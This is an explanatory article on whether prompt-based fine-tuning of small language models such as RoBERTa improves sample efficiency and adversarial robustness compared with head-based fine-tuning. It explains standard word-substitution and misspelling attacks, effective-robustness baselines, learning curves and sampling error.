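# Training-set size and adversarial robustness in prompt-based fine-tuning: sample efficiency and effective robustness

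## What are prompt-based fine-tuning and robust accuracy?

Text classification means sorting text into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative film reviews. Most classifiers since the late 2010s start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict missing words in a large body of ordinary text. Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on labelled examples of the task.

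Fine-tuning needs some way of turning the network's output into a category. Head-based fine-tuning adds a new output layer to do this. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead places the text next to a sentence with a blank and trains the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the right category. The choice of method may affect how many labelled examples a classifier needs and how often it fails when someone deliberately alters the text to mislead it. Most of the experiments on these effects date from 2021 to 2023 and use models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), chiefly BERT and RoBERTa. These models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

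### One review, two classifiers

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a positive film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", that a classifier labels correctly until someone misspells a word.

RoBERTa-base converts each token of the review (a word or part of one) into a list of 768 numbers. It does the same for a special marker at the front of the text, and head-based fine-tuning uses that marker's list as a summary of the whole review. New layers, called the head, turn the list into one score per class. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023), the RoBERTa head has a dense layer of 768 × 768 weights followed by a layer of 768 × C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the head has 591,360 weights,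 excluding bias terms. All of them start at random values, and training then adjusts the head and the pretrained network together. Raman and colleagues call this method MLP-FT, after "multilayer perceptron", the technical name for such a head.

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) gives a much lower count of 2,048 new parameters for a two-class task with the larger RoBERTa-large, because it includes only the final output matrix. Even 2,048 randomly initialised parameters are a lot to learn from, say, 32 labelled reviews.

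Prompt-based fine-tuning gives the same model a longer text: "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness. This movie is ____." The added sentence is the template. The classifier reuses a layer the model learned during pretraining, which scores every word in its vocabulary as a filler for a blank. This adds no new parameters and only requires choosing an answer word for each class, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative.

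The training loss involves only the answer words. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, write it as follows, if M(w) is the raw score that the model assigns to the word w at the blank:

q(positive) = exp M(great) / (exp M(great) + exp M(terrible))

loss = −ln q(correct class)

Suppose "great" scores 3 and "terrible" scores 1. Then q(positive) is about 0.88, and the loss on this positive review is about 0.13. If the review were labeled negative, the same scores would give a loss of about 2.13, and training would change the weights much more. A word such as "long" may well score higher than both at the blank, but the calculation uses only the scores for "great" and "terrible". Training updates all the model's weights, as in the head-based method.

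Raman and colleagues named their version Model-tuning Via Prompts, or MVP. In MVP, a class can have several answer words (great, good, amazing), and the highest-scoring word sets the class's score. MVP also runs the review through several templates and averages the scores. Their main experiments use four templates and one answer word per class.

Gao and colleagues argue that prompt-based fine-tuning should help because the model already filled in blanks during pretraining, so the new task is closer to the old one and the model no longer has to learn from the labelled examples what the outputs of a randomly initialized layer mean. It is far less obvious whether the same reasoning applies to attacked inputs.

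Prompt-based fine-tuning changes the whole model, unlike two other methods that use prompts. In in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous, the user places a few solved reviews in front of the new one, and the model completes the text without any change to its weights. The solved examples must fit in the input, which Gao and colleagues say is limited to 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and 512 for RoBERTa. Soft prompt tuning freezes the pretrained network and trains only a small set of extra parameters that accompany the input. A finding about the robustness of prompt-based fine-tuning therefore may not hold for a chatbot with a well-written prompt.

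### PET and LM-BFF

Two methods turned prompt-based fine-tuning into a technique for very small training sets, or few-shot learning. The older one is Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), by Schick and Schütze. Their difficulty was that someone with a few dozen labelled reviews has no large validation set, and so cannot tell a good template from a bad one. PET therefore uses several:

1. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each template.
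2. The copies jointly label a large pile of unlabelled reviews, with probabilities in place of hard verdicts.
3. A final classifier trains on that pile.

The final classifier in full PET has an ordinary classification head and is trained on labels from prompt-tuned models. A variant, iPET, repeats the labelling over several generations and makes the training set five times larger each time. Schick and Schütze also add ordinary word prediction to the loss, with a weight of one in ten thousand, to keep the model from forgetting its pretraining.

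Later work uses the name PET more loosely. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) uses PET for the group of prompt-tuned models alone, without the unlabelled text, and iPET only for the version that uses unlabelled text.

LM-BFF ("better few-shot fine-tuning of language models"), the method of Gao and colleagues, uses no unlabelled text. It can search for templates automatically, using a second language model to propose the wording. It also adds demonstrations by placing one solved example from each class next to the review, preferably one with similar content. The input then looks like an in-context learning prompt, but training still updates the model's weights.

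Gao and colleagues measure training data by K, the number of labelled examples per class. Their standard setting is K = 16, which makes 32 training examples when the classes are positive and negative reviews. They limit the validation set to the same size because they found that extra validation data gives a considerable advantage, so K = 16 uses 64 labelled reviews in total. If a paper reports total examples instead of K, its figure needs converting before the two can be compared.

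### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after an attacker has altered them within set limits. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and the attacker's changes cause it to misclassify 50 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%.

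Pruthi and colleagues formally define robustness as a worst-case measure. A test sentence scores 1 if the model classifies every allowed alteration of it correctly and 0 otherwise, and robustness is the average of these scores. If the model correctly labels a thousand misspelled versions of the "triumph" review as positive but labels one as negative, the review scores 0.

Most kinds of alteration have too many versions to test them all, so researchers run a search program and report what it finds. The search may miss an alteration that would have caused an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, as Pruthi and colleagues note of their own greedy search, and the figure means little without the name of the attack.

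### How the attacks search

The standard word-substitution attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built for an attacker who cannot see inside the model and can only submit texts and read off the predictions with their confidence scores. On the "triumph" review it would proceed roughly like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence in "positive" falls. "Triumph" and "beautiful" would probably rank high. Function words such as "in" and "its" drop out.
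2. For the top-ranked word, fetch up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors, and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence, and discard it if an automatic measure of sentence similarity falls below a threshold.
4. Submit the remaining versions to the model. If any of them flips the prediction, return the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, keep the substitution that lowers confidence most and move to the next word.

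Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on film-review sentences averaging 20 words, using about 166 queries per review and changing 16.7% of the words. BertAttack, a relative of TextFooler, takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions for a blank. TextBugger, as Raman and colleagues use it, searches a smaller set of neighbouring words.

Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling attack allows four kinds of edit: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They leave the first and last letters alone and skip words of fewer than four letters, because psychological studies found that people could still read words whose inner letters were jumbled. The program tries possible edits one at a time until one flips the prediction. If two edits are allowed, it keeps the one that lowered the model's confidence most and searches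 for a second. In their illustration, writing "beuatiful" for "beautiful" changes the prediction for the "triumph" review from positive to negative, and so does dropping the "o" from "downbeat".

Without limits these searches can wreck a text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, observed that some attacks replaced every word in a sentence if nothing stopped them, and proposed four common constraints for word substitution:

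- The altered text must keep a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same.
- The attacker may consider at most 50 synonyms for each word.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in short news items and 10% in long film reviews.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

Raman and colleagues attack 1,000 test items. They allow the attacks to change at most 30% of the words for news and 10% for their other datasets, and leave the attacks' other constraints unchanged.

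Two papers can both report "robust accuracy under TextFooler" but have run quite different tests if they let the attacker change different shares of the words. The "triumph" review has nine words. A 30% limit lets the attacker change two of them. A 10% limit comes to 0.9 words, so the attacker can change one word if the software rounds up and none if it rounds down.

### Attacks on one model, and fixed test sets

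TextFooler and the misspelling search query the model under test and tailor their alterations to it, so each model is tested on its own worst case or an approximation of it. This is slow, and Raman and colleagues report that each attack takes about a day on one graphics processor. The attacks also let through some alterations that change the meaning of the text.

The alternative is a fixed adversarial test set, prepared once and given unchanged to every model. The main one here is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). They gathered examples from 14 attack methods, including human-written collections. They ran the automatic word-level attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only alterations that fooled all three. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, then had people check the rest.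 AdvGLUE has 4,978 items, 1,420 of them film-review sentences.

Only about 10% of the generated examples passed the human check, which required at least four of five annotators to agree on a label that matched the original. Jin and colleagues had reported that human labels for original and attacked film reviews agreed 92% of the time. The two figures come from different attacks and standards of agreement, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, some of the "failures" in any model-specific test are probably texts whose correct label had changed or become unclear, and counting them as errors makes measured robust accuracy too low.

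Fixed sets have a different weakness, because their alterations were made to fool a model other than the one being tested. When Jin and colleagues gave two models altered long film reviews that had fooled a third, the two still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. Keeping only examples that fool several models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A fixed set also contains only items selected for difficulty, while robust accuracy as defined above covers all test inputs, including those that no attack could flip. A 40% score on AdvGLUE is therefore not equivalent to a 40% score under TextFooler.

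Neither kind of test covers natural shift, in which there is no attacker and the test data come from a different source, such as product reviews instead of film reviews.

### Learning curves, and why they wobble

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of training examples. To draw one, researchers repeatedly train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, began at 10 examples, increased the number roughly exponentially up to the full dataset, and repeated every point four times, for 1,892 training runs across all their tasks. Raman and colleagues trained on fractions of a dataset from 0.05% to 10%. For a news dataset with four classes, the smallest fraction was 60 examples, or about 15 per class. Researchers still use learning curves with larger models. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for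 Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) has curves for Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples.

The curves are unreliable at the left-hand end, where training sets are small, partly because the results depend on which examples are drawn. A sample of 16 positive reviews might include dry praise like "relentless" or only reviews that call the film wonderful. Gao and colleagues therefore average over five random draws.

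The other part is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. According to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), the seed controls the initial values of new weights in fine-tuning, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new weights, but order and dropout still vary. The effect can be large. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa on the same data split gave a mean accuracy of 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139.

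Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, separate these causes by repeating training many times. To study the order of examples, for instance, they train with ten different orders while holding everything else fixed, then repeat that for 100 different settings of everything else. The spread inside each group of ten reflects the order, and the spread between the group averages reflects all the other causes. They call order important if the average spread inside the groups is larger than the spread between the group averages. Few studies can include a thousand runs per cause, and the learning curves in this field usually use three to five runs per point.

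*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) finds that a small tuned model needs about 100 labelled examples on average to match a large general one, and that allowing for variation between runs raises this number by 100 to 200%. A gap between two curves at K = 16 is credible only if it is clearly wider than the variation between runs.

These measures let us compare the two ways of fine-tuning on sample efficiency and effective robustness. A prompt-tuned model is more sample-efficient if it reaches a given accuracy, on clean or attacked reviews, with fewer labelled examples than a model with a new head. Effective robustness is robust accuracy compared at equal clean accuracy. When both models classify 85 of 100 untouched reviews correctly, the prompt-tuned model has higher effective robustness if it still classifies more of its 85 correctly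 after an attacker changes words in them.

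## How is effective robustness measured when training-set size varies?

Two training runs rarely end with the same clean accuracy, so comparing prompt-based and head-based fine-tuning at equal clean accuracy requires an adjustment. For example, after training on 32 labelled reviews, one classifier may get 88% of unaltered reviews right and the other 75%. The usual method of adjustment comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers on standard photographs and on photographs from other sources. They calculated how far each model's accuracy on the photographs from other sources exceeded what its standard accuracy would predict.

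### Effective and relative robustness

They illustrate the problem with two models. Model A classifies 80% of the standard images correctly and 75% of the shifted ones. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point ahead on the shifted images, but its accuracy fell 14 points between the two tests, while A's fell only 5. Taori and colleagues would therefore call A the more robust model.

To make this precise, let acc1(f) be the accuracy of a model f on the standard test set and acc2(f) its accuracy on the shifted set. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy x typically reach. Effective robustness is the distance above that baseline:

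ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f))

An ordinary model has ρ close to 0. Model A has a higher ρ than model B if β rises by more than one point in total as standard accuracy goes from 80% to 90%. Directly comparing the drops of 5 and 14 points amounts to assuming that β rises by one point for every point of standard accuracy, which may be wrong.

A change to the training method can raise ρ and still be useless, because it may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ with the model f it came from:

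τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f)

The two measures, ρ and τ, can have opposite signs. One test in the study uses short runs of nearly identical video frames and counts a run as wrong if the model misclassifies any frame in it. Versions of ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images had an average ρ of 4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points on this test. On average, they got more runs right than their standard accuracy would predict, but fewer than the unmodified network.

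For attacked text, acc1 is clean accuracy and acc2 is robust accuracy. If f is a head-tuned model and f′ is a prompt-tuned model trained on the same examples, the definitions give

τ(f′) = [β(acc1(f′)) − β(acc1(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is the gain in robust accuracy that higher clean accuracy would bring anyway. The second is the gain in effective robustness, which shows whether prompting changes how a model with a given clean accuracy responds to attack. Someone with 32 labelled reviews and a classifier to deploy cares about the sum of the two.

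### Fitting the baseline

Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 standard models, which had trained only on the usual ImageNet photographs and without any special robustness method. Straight lines suit accuracies poorly, since they eventually run above 100% or below 0%. The fit therefore uses the logit, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near both ends. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline with a slope w and an intercept b:

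logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head-tuned model has clean accuracy 0.70 and robust accuracy 0.20, and another has 0.90 and 0.40. A prompt-tuned model has 0.80 and 0.38. Its effective robustness takes four steps to work out:

1. Convert the baseline accuracies. The clean values 0.70 and 0.90 become 0.847 and 2.197, and the robust values 0.20 and 0.40 become −1.386 and −0.405.
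2. Draw the line through the two points. Its slope is w = 0.981 / 1.350 = 0.727, and its intercept is b = −2.002.
3. Read off the line at clean accuracy 0.80, whose logit is 1.386. The result is 0.727 × 1.386 − 2.002 = −0.995, which converts back to a robust accuracy of about 0.27.
4. Subtract. The prompt-tuned model has ρ = 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.11.

A straight line on ordinary axes would predict 0.30 at clean accuracy 0.80, and ρ would be 0.08, so more than a quarter of the apparent advantage depends on the choice of axes. Some researchers replace the logit with the probit, which is based on the normal distribution and would predict about 0.28 here. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found nearly perfect logit and probit fits on two image datasets. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.998 against 0.996 on one dataset and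 0.996 against 0.995 on the other.

Two points always fit a line exactly, so a baseline like the invented one can't show whether a line is the right shape. Taori and colleagues had 78 models, enough to check the fit. R² rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, but was only 0.83 on one of the video datasets.

The same baseline can show how much of the gap in robust accuracy between two models trained on the same 32 reviews comes from clean accuracy. Suppose the head-tuned model has clean accuracy 0.75 and robust accuracy 0.23, which puts it on the baseline, and the prompt-tuned model has clean accuracy 0.88 and robust accuracy 0.45. The baseline at 0.88 is about 0.36, so higher clean accuracy accounts for about 13 points of the 22-point gap and ρ for the other 9. Reporting only the 22-point gap would hide this split.

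### Why training-set size traces a curve

Few fine-tuning studies have 78 different models available. Researchers can more easily get models with a wide range of clean accuracies by training one kind of model on samples of different sizes. These models give a usable baseline if they stay on the same curve as training-set size changes.

For natural shift in images, the evidence mostly supports this. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy fell on both the standard images and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the same line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between the two accuracies across training-set sizes, training durations and network designs. CLIP is a family of models that learn from captioned images and are unusually robust to natural shift. In *Data Determines Distributional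 Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) relied on these earlier results to rule out the size of CLIP's training set, 400 million images, as the cause of that robustness. Their own experiments suggested that the cause was the diversity of the images. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) describes the line as depending only on the training distribution and the two test distributions, not on the number of training samples.

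A plausible reason is that a larger random sample adds more examples of the same kind. These help the model learn the task better, which improves its performance on both test sets, but they don't prepare it for the new source in particular.

There are exceptions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports an average robustness score that rises from 0.42 to 0.66 with ten times the data and to 0.70 with twenty times. That score is not ρ, so the result doesn't directly contradict the others, but it is a reason to check the assumption on each new task. Taori and colleagues warn that their samples were all smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data might start to improve effective robustness once standard accuracy is nearly saturated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse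 the relationship, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse on shifted data.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, applied the approach to language models under natural shift. They trained each kind of model on samples of many sizes, tuned the training settings separately for each size, and interpolated between the results to estimate shifted accuracy at any standard accuracy. Raman and colleagues similarly compared the prompt-tuned and head-tuned curves under attack. If the head-tuned curve is β, the vertical gap between the curves is ρ.

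Two models with equal clean accuracy will usually have trained on different numbers of examples. If prompting needs fewer examples, a prompt-tuned model trained on 60 might be compared with a head-tuned model trained on 300. The curves are also comparable only where their clean accuracies overlap. If the head-tuned curve starts at 85%, it has no baseline for a prompt-tuned model at 75% unless someone extends the fitted line beyond its data.

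All this evidence for a stable line concerns natural shift, and attacks may behave differently. Taori and colleagues say that β may follow other trends for other kinds of shift, and Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a case where the curve eventually slopes downward. One input feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and is hard to attack. Many fainter features together allow more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all. In this case, any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 1.9% at 99.9%. If extra training data helped a model pick up the faint features, it would raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

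Although real text classifiers may not resemble this construction, it means that researchers have to measure the curve for each task and attack. They can still compare a prompt-tuned curve with a head-tuned one at equal clean accuracy, but can't assume that other ordinary models would fall on the head-tuned curve.

### Slope and height

A steeper robustness curve means that robust accuracy grows faster as the model improves. It implies that one method is more robust than another only if both curves start at the same point and one is steeper from there on.

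Effective robustness depends on a curve's height at a given clean accuracy, so one curve can be steeper than another and still show less of it. Suppose that as clean accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.90, robust accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.20 to 0.40 with head tuning and from 0.10 to 0.46 with prompt tuning. The prompt-tuned curve is steeper, with a slope of 1.8 against 1.0, but it is lower until the two cross at a clean accuracy of 0.825. If clean accuracy on a task stalls at 0.78, prompt tuning is the worse choice. A third curve rising from 0.35 to 0.50 would be flatter than both but higher throughout.

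Slope also depends on the axes. The head-tuned curve has a slope of 1 on ordinary axes and 0.73 on logit axes. For a very fragile method whose robust accuracy rises from 0.02 to 0.10 over the same range, the slopes are 0.4 and about 1.26, respectively. The fragile method's curve is therefore steeper than the head-tuned curve on logit axes, although its robust accuracy is far lower at both ends of the range.

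The slope carries some information about a single curve. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared accuracy on the original test sets of two image datasets with accuracy on newly collected ones, and found slopes of 1.1 and 1.7. A slope above 1 means that the drop in accuracy between the two tests shrinks as models get better. The steeper slope for the second dataset doesn't mean that its models are more robust than models for the first.

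### Weak classifiers that look robust

A classifier that labels every review "positive" gets half of a balanced test set right. No misspelling or synonym can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 50%. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) uses such a classifier to explain why a useful measure must require correct answers as well as stability under attack. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that only a constant classifier could be stable on every possible input, and defines "astuteness" as the share of inputs on which a model is both accurate and stable. Robust accuracy, as used here, already requires correct answers, but at the smallest training sizes a model can still score 50% by giving every input the same label.

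Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and a classifier that always gives the same answer reaches that limit because an attack cannot change its predictions. Another model with 50% clean accuracy might rely on weak cues and fall to nearly 0% under attack. Near chance, the height of the curve therefore mostly reflects how many models give the same answer to every input. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) observes that a model can reach chance-level robust accuracy with any amount of data, and that one of its curves of robust accuracy against training-set size is almost flat at first for this reason.

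Collapsed models can badly distort a baseline. If a constant classifier at (0.50, 0.50) is added to the two earlier baseline points at (0.70, 0.20) and (0.90, 0.40), the best-fitting line on logit axes slopes slightly downward. The line's prediction at clean accuracy 0.80 rises from 0.27 to 0.35, and the prompt-tuned model's ρ falls from 0.11 to 0.03.

Averaging over random seeds can do the reverse. Suppose one run of a head-tuned method collapses to (0.50, 0.50) and another succeeds with (0.90, 0.40). Their average, (0.70, 0.45), is 25 points above the original baseline, although the successful run lies exactly on it. This matters most for training sets of a few dozen examples, where some runs may fail to learn the task at all. Plotting each run separately or checking how often a model predicts each class exposes the problem. Researchers can also set a minimum accuracy for the fit, as Shi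 and colleagues did when they discarded CLIP models below 5% on ImageNet.

The relative drop, (acc1 − acc2) / acc1, has a related flaw. It is zero, a perfect score, for a constant classifier. A model that falls from 60% to 45% has a relative drop of 25%, and one that falls from 90% to 60% has a relative drop of 33%. The weaker model therefore looks more robust, even though the stronger one classifies 15 more reviews per hundred correctly under attack.

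*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software that predicts the paths of road users. In one test, unfamiliar traffic scenes increased a main error measure by about 11% for a deliberately crude predictor and by 20 to 23% for four better ones. The crude predictor's errors on those scenes were still more than twice as large as those of any other model. *ControlledShifts* therefore scores every model separately for quality and stability.

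Away from chance, the relative drop can instead be unfair to weak models. The two baseline models at (0.70, 0.20) and (0.90, 0.40) both have ρ = 0, but their relative drops are 71% and 56%. The measure treats models as equally robust if they keep the same fraction of their clean accuracy, which amounts to assuming that the baseline is a straight line through the origin. Real baselines seldom are. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under image noise, calls a version of this measure independent of absolute performance, but also reports a linear relationship between the two. Publishing both accuracies is safer because readers can then calculate any drop. *VanillaBench* (2026) does this for image classifiers on the grounds that the trade-off between the two accuracies is two-dimensional.

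### Test sets filtered against a model

Some test sets contain only items that an earlier model got wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of downloaded photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against standard accuracy and found a sharp bend, or "knee", at about 76%, which is ResNet-50's own standard accuracy. Models below that point scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% for 200 classes). Above it, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

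The filter causes the bend. It keeps only images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and weaker models tend to misclassify them too. Somewhat better models get some of them right, and scores then climb quickly as models improve because the set contains none of the easy images that all models classify correctly. Taori and colleagues report a similar case in language. On Swag, a filtered test of common sense, the best model at publication scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%, but BERT scored 86% two months later.

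A single straight line is the wrong baseline for such a set because it would pass above the models near the bend and below those at either end. The filter alone would then give the first group a negative ρ and the second a positive one. Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line on each side of the bend. AdvGLUE's word-level items went through a comparable filter, so a robustness curve measured on AdvGLUE might bend near the accuracy of the BERT and RoBERTa models used for the filtering. A few-shot classifier well below that accuracy could score poorly however it was fine-tuned.

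### Models trained on different data

The baseline also assumes that clean accuracy is comparable across models. Shi and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when models are trained on data from different sources. They compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, the YFCC models seemed more robust over most of the accuracy range, but when it was measured on YFCC images, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. In both cases, the models that seemed more robust were those whose training data did not match the clean test. The mismatch lowered their clean accuracy, which in turn lowered the shifted accuracy that the baseline predicted for them.

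Their solution is a baseline that uses accuracy on two standard test sets, x and y, one for each source of training data:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

They applied it to models trained on either ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested the models on a shifted version of CIFAR-10. When the baseline used only the standard CIFAR-10 test, the ImageNet models had an average ρ of 3.91 points. When the baseline also used the standard ImageNet test, their average fell to 0.56 points.

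A comparison of head-based and prompt-based fine-tuning avoids most of this difficulty if both methods start from the same pretrained model and use the same labelled examples. The difficulty returns if one method also trains on unlabelled reviews, or if a small RoBERTa is compared with a larger model pretrained on different data. A positive ρ could then come from the data rather than the prompt.

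### Sampling error

Every accuracy in these calculations is an estimate from a limited number of test items. If a model gets a share p of n randomly chosen items right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.43 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0157 and the margin is about 3 points either way. Halving the margin would take 4,000 items, which requires a lot of compute when attacks are slow and model-specific.

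Raman and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.9 ± 0.5% under TextFooler for a prompt-tuned RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The 0.5 describes the variation between three random seeds. All three runs used the same 1,000 test items, so the 0.5 does not include variation from the choice of test items.

When two models take the same test, the uncertainty in the gap between them is smaller than their separate margins of error suggest, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that out of 1,000 reviews, only the first model misclassifies 120 and only the second misclassifies 80. The gap is 4 points, with a margin of about 2.8. With separate test sets and accuracies near 40%, the margin would be about 4.3, and the gap could easily be due to chance. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, notes that the same cancellation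 can hide changes in a single system. On a fixed set of 1,000 altered reviews, a model might lose 60 correct answers and gain 50, so its accuracy would drop by only one point although 110 outcomes had changed.

Estimates of effective robustness include errors from both accuracies and from the baseline. In the worked example, with 1,000 test reviews, the errors in the two accuracies alone give ρ = 0.11 a margin of error of about 3 points. To estimate the error from the baseline, Taori and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their standard models and refitted the line to each. A few-shot study with five or six training-set sizes has much less to resample, and its baseline may be the largest source of error.

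None of these margins accounts for a weak attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but that random sampling does not work for the worst case, because the result depends on how well the attacker searches. They add that existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may work poorly against a new one. Jin and colleagues developed TextFooler before prompt-based fine-tuning became common. If its search suits models with ordinary output layers better, prompt-tuned models will show a positive ρ that a better-adapted attack would reduce, no matter how many reviews are in the test set.

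## How many labelled examples does a prompt save on clean accuracy?

The gap between two learning curves can be measured as the difference in accuracy after training on the same number of examples, or as the difference in the number of examples needed to reach the same accuracy. The second measure is more useful to anyone paying for labels. Le Scao and Rush measured it for prompt-based and head-based fine-tuning on unaltered text.

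### The experiment

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on eight tasks: MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, and seven from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In one example from BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, the passage says that chess players rarely announce "check" in formal competitions, and the question is whether you always have to say it. The prompt-tuned model answers by filling a blank with "yes" or "no".

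Le Scao and Rush trained both methods on the same samples of increasing size, four times at each size. They adjusted the training settings until the head matched a published baseline, then used the same settings for the prompt. If these settings favour either method, they probably favour the head, at least on large samples.

Fine-tuning sometimes fails outright with either method. To keep failed runs from distorting the curves, Le Scao and Rush plotted, for each training-set size, the best score that any run had reached with that many examples or fewer, so their curves never fall.

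### From two curves to one number

Let n_H(a) be the number of examples the head needs to reach accuracy a, and n_P(a) the number the prompt needs. The data advantage of the prompt at that accuracy is

D(a) = n_H(a) − n_P(a)

This exists only for accuracies that both methods reach, a band that Le Scao and Rush call the comparison window. If the band runs from a₁ to a₂, the average data advantage is the area between the curves inside it, divided by its height:

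average advantage = (1 / (a₂ − a₁)) × ∫ D(a) da, from a₁ to a₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head needs 300 examples to reach 70% accuracy and 900 to reach 80%, while the prompt needs 100 and 500 respectively. The prompt then saves 200 examples at 70% and 400 at 80%. If both curves are straight lines between these points, the area between them is 10 percentage points times an average width of 300 examples, or 3,000. Dividing by the 10 points gives an average advantage of 300 examples.

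The average doesn't show how the proportion saved changes with accuracy. At 70% the prompt needs a third as many examples as the head, and at 80% it needs more than half as many, although the number saved has doubled. The top of the band also tends to contribute most to the average, because learning curves flatten and each further point of accuracy takes more examples. At an accuracy that the head reaches with 200 examples, the prompt can save at most 200, so an average in the thousands must come mainly from much larger training sets.

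### Results on eight tasks

| Task | What the model decides | Average examples saved by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 752 ± 46 |
| MultiRC | Which proposed answers to a question about a passage are right | 384 ± 378 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 288 ± 242 |
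| RTE | Whether a sentence follows from another | 282 ± 34 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 281 ± 137 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open | 90 ± 2 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −424 ± 74 |

Le Scao and Rush conclude that a prompt is often worth hundreds of data points. The evidence is clear for MNLI, BoolQ, RTE and CB, but much weaker for COPA and MultiRC, where the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimate. On MultiRC, the model with a classification head never did better than always giving the most common answer, so it shared almost no band of scores with the prompted model. Le Scao and Rush therefore used the full range of scores and describe the result as a lower bound.

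The exception is WiC, where the head outperformed the prompt by a wide margin. Schick and Schütze had already found prompts ineffective on this task in their work on PET.

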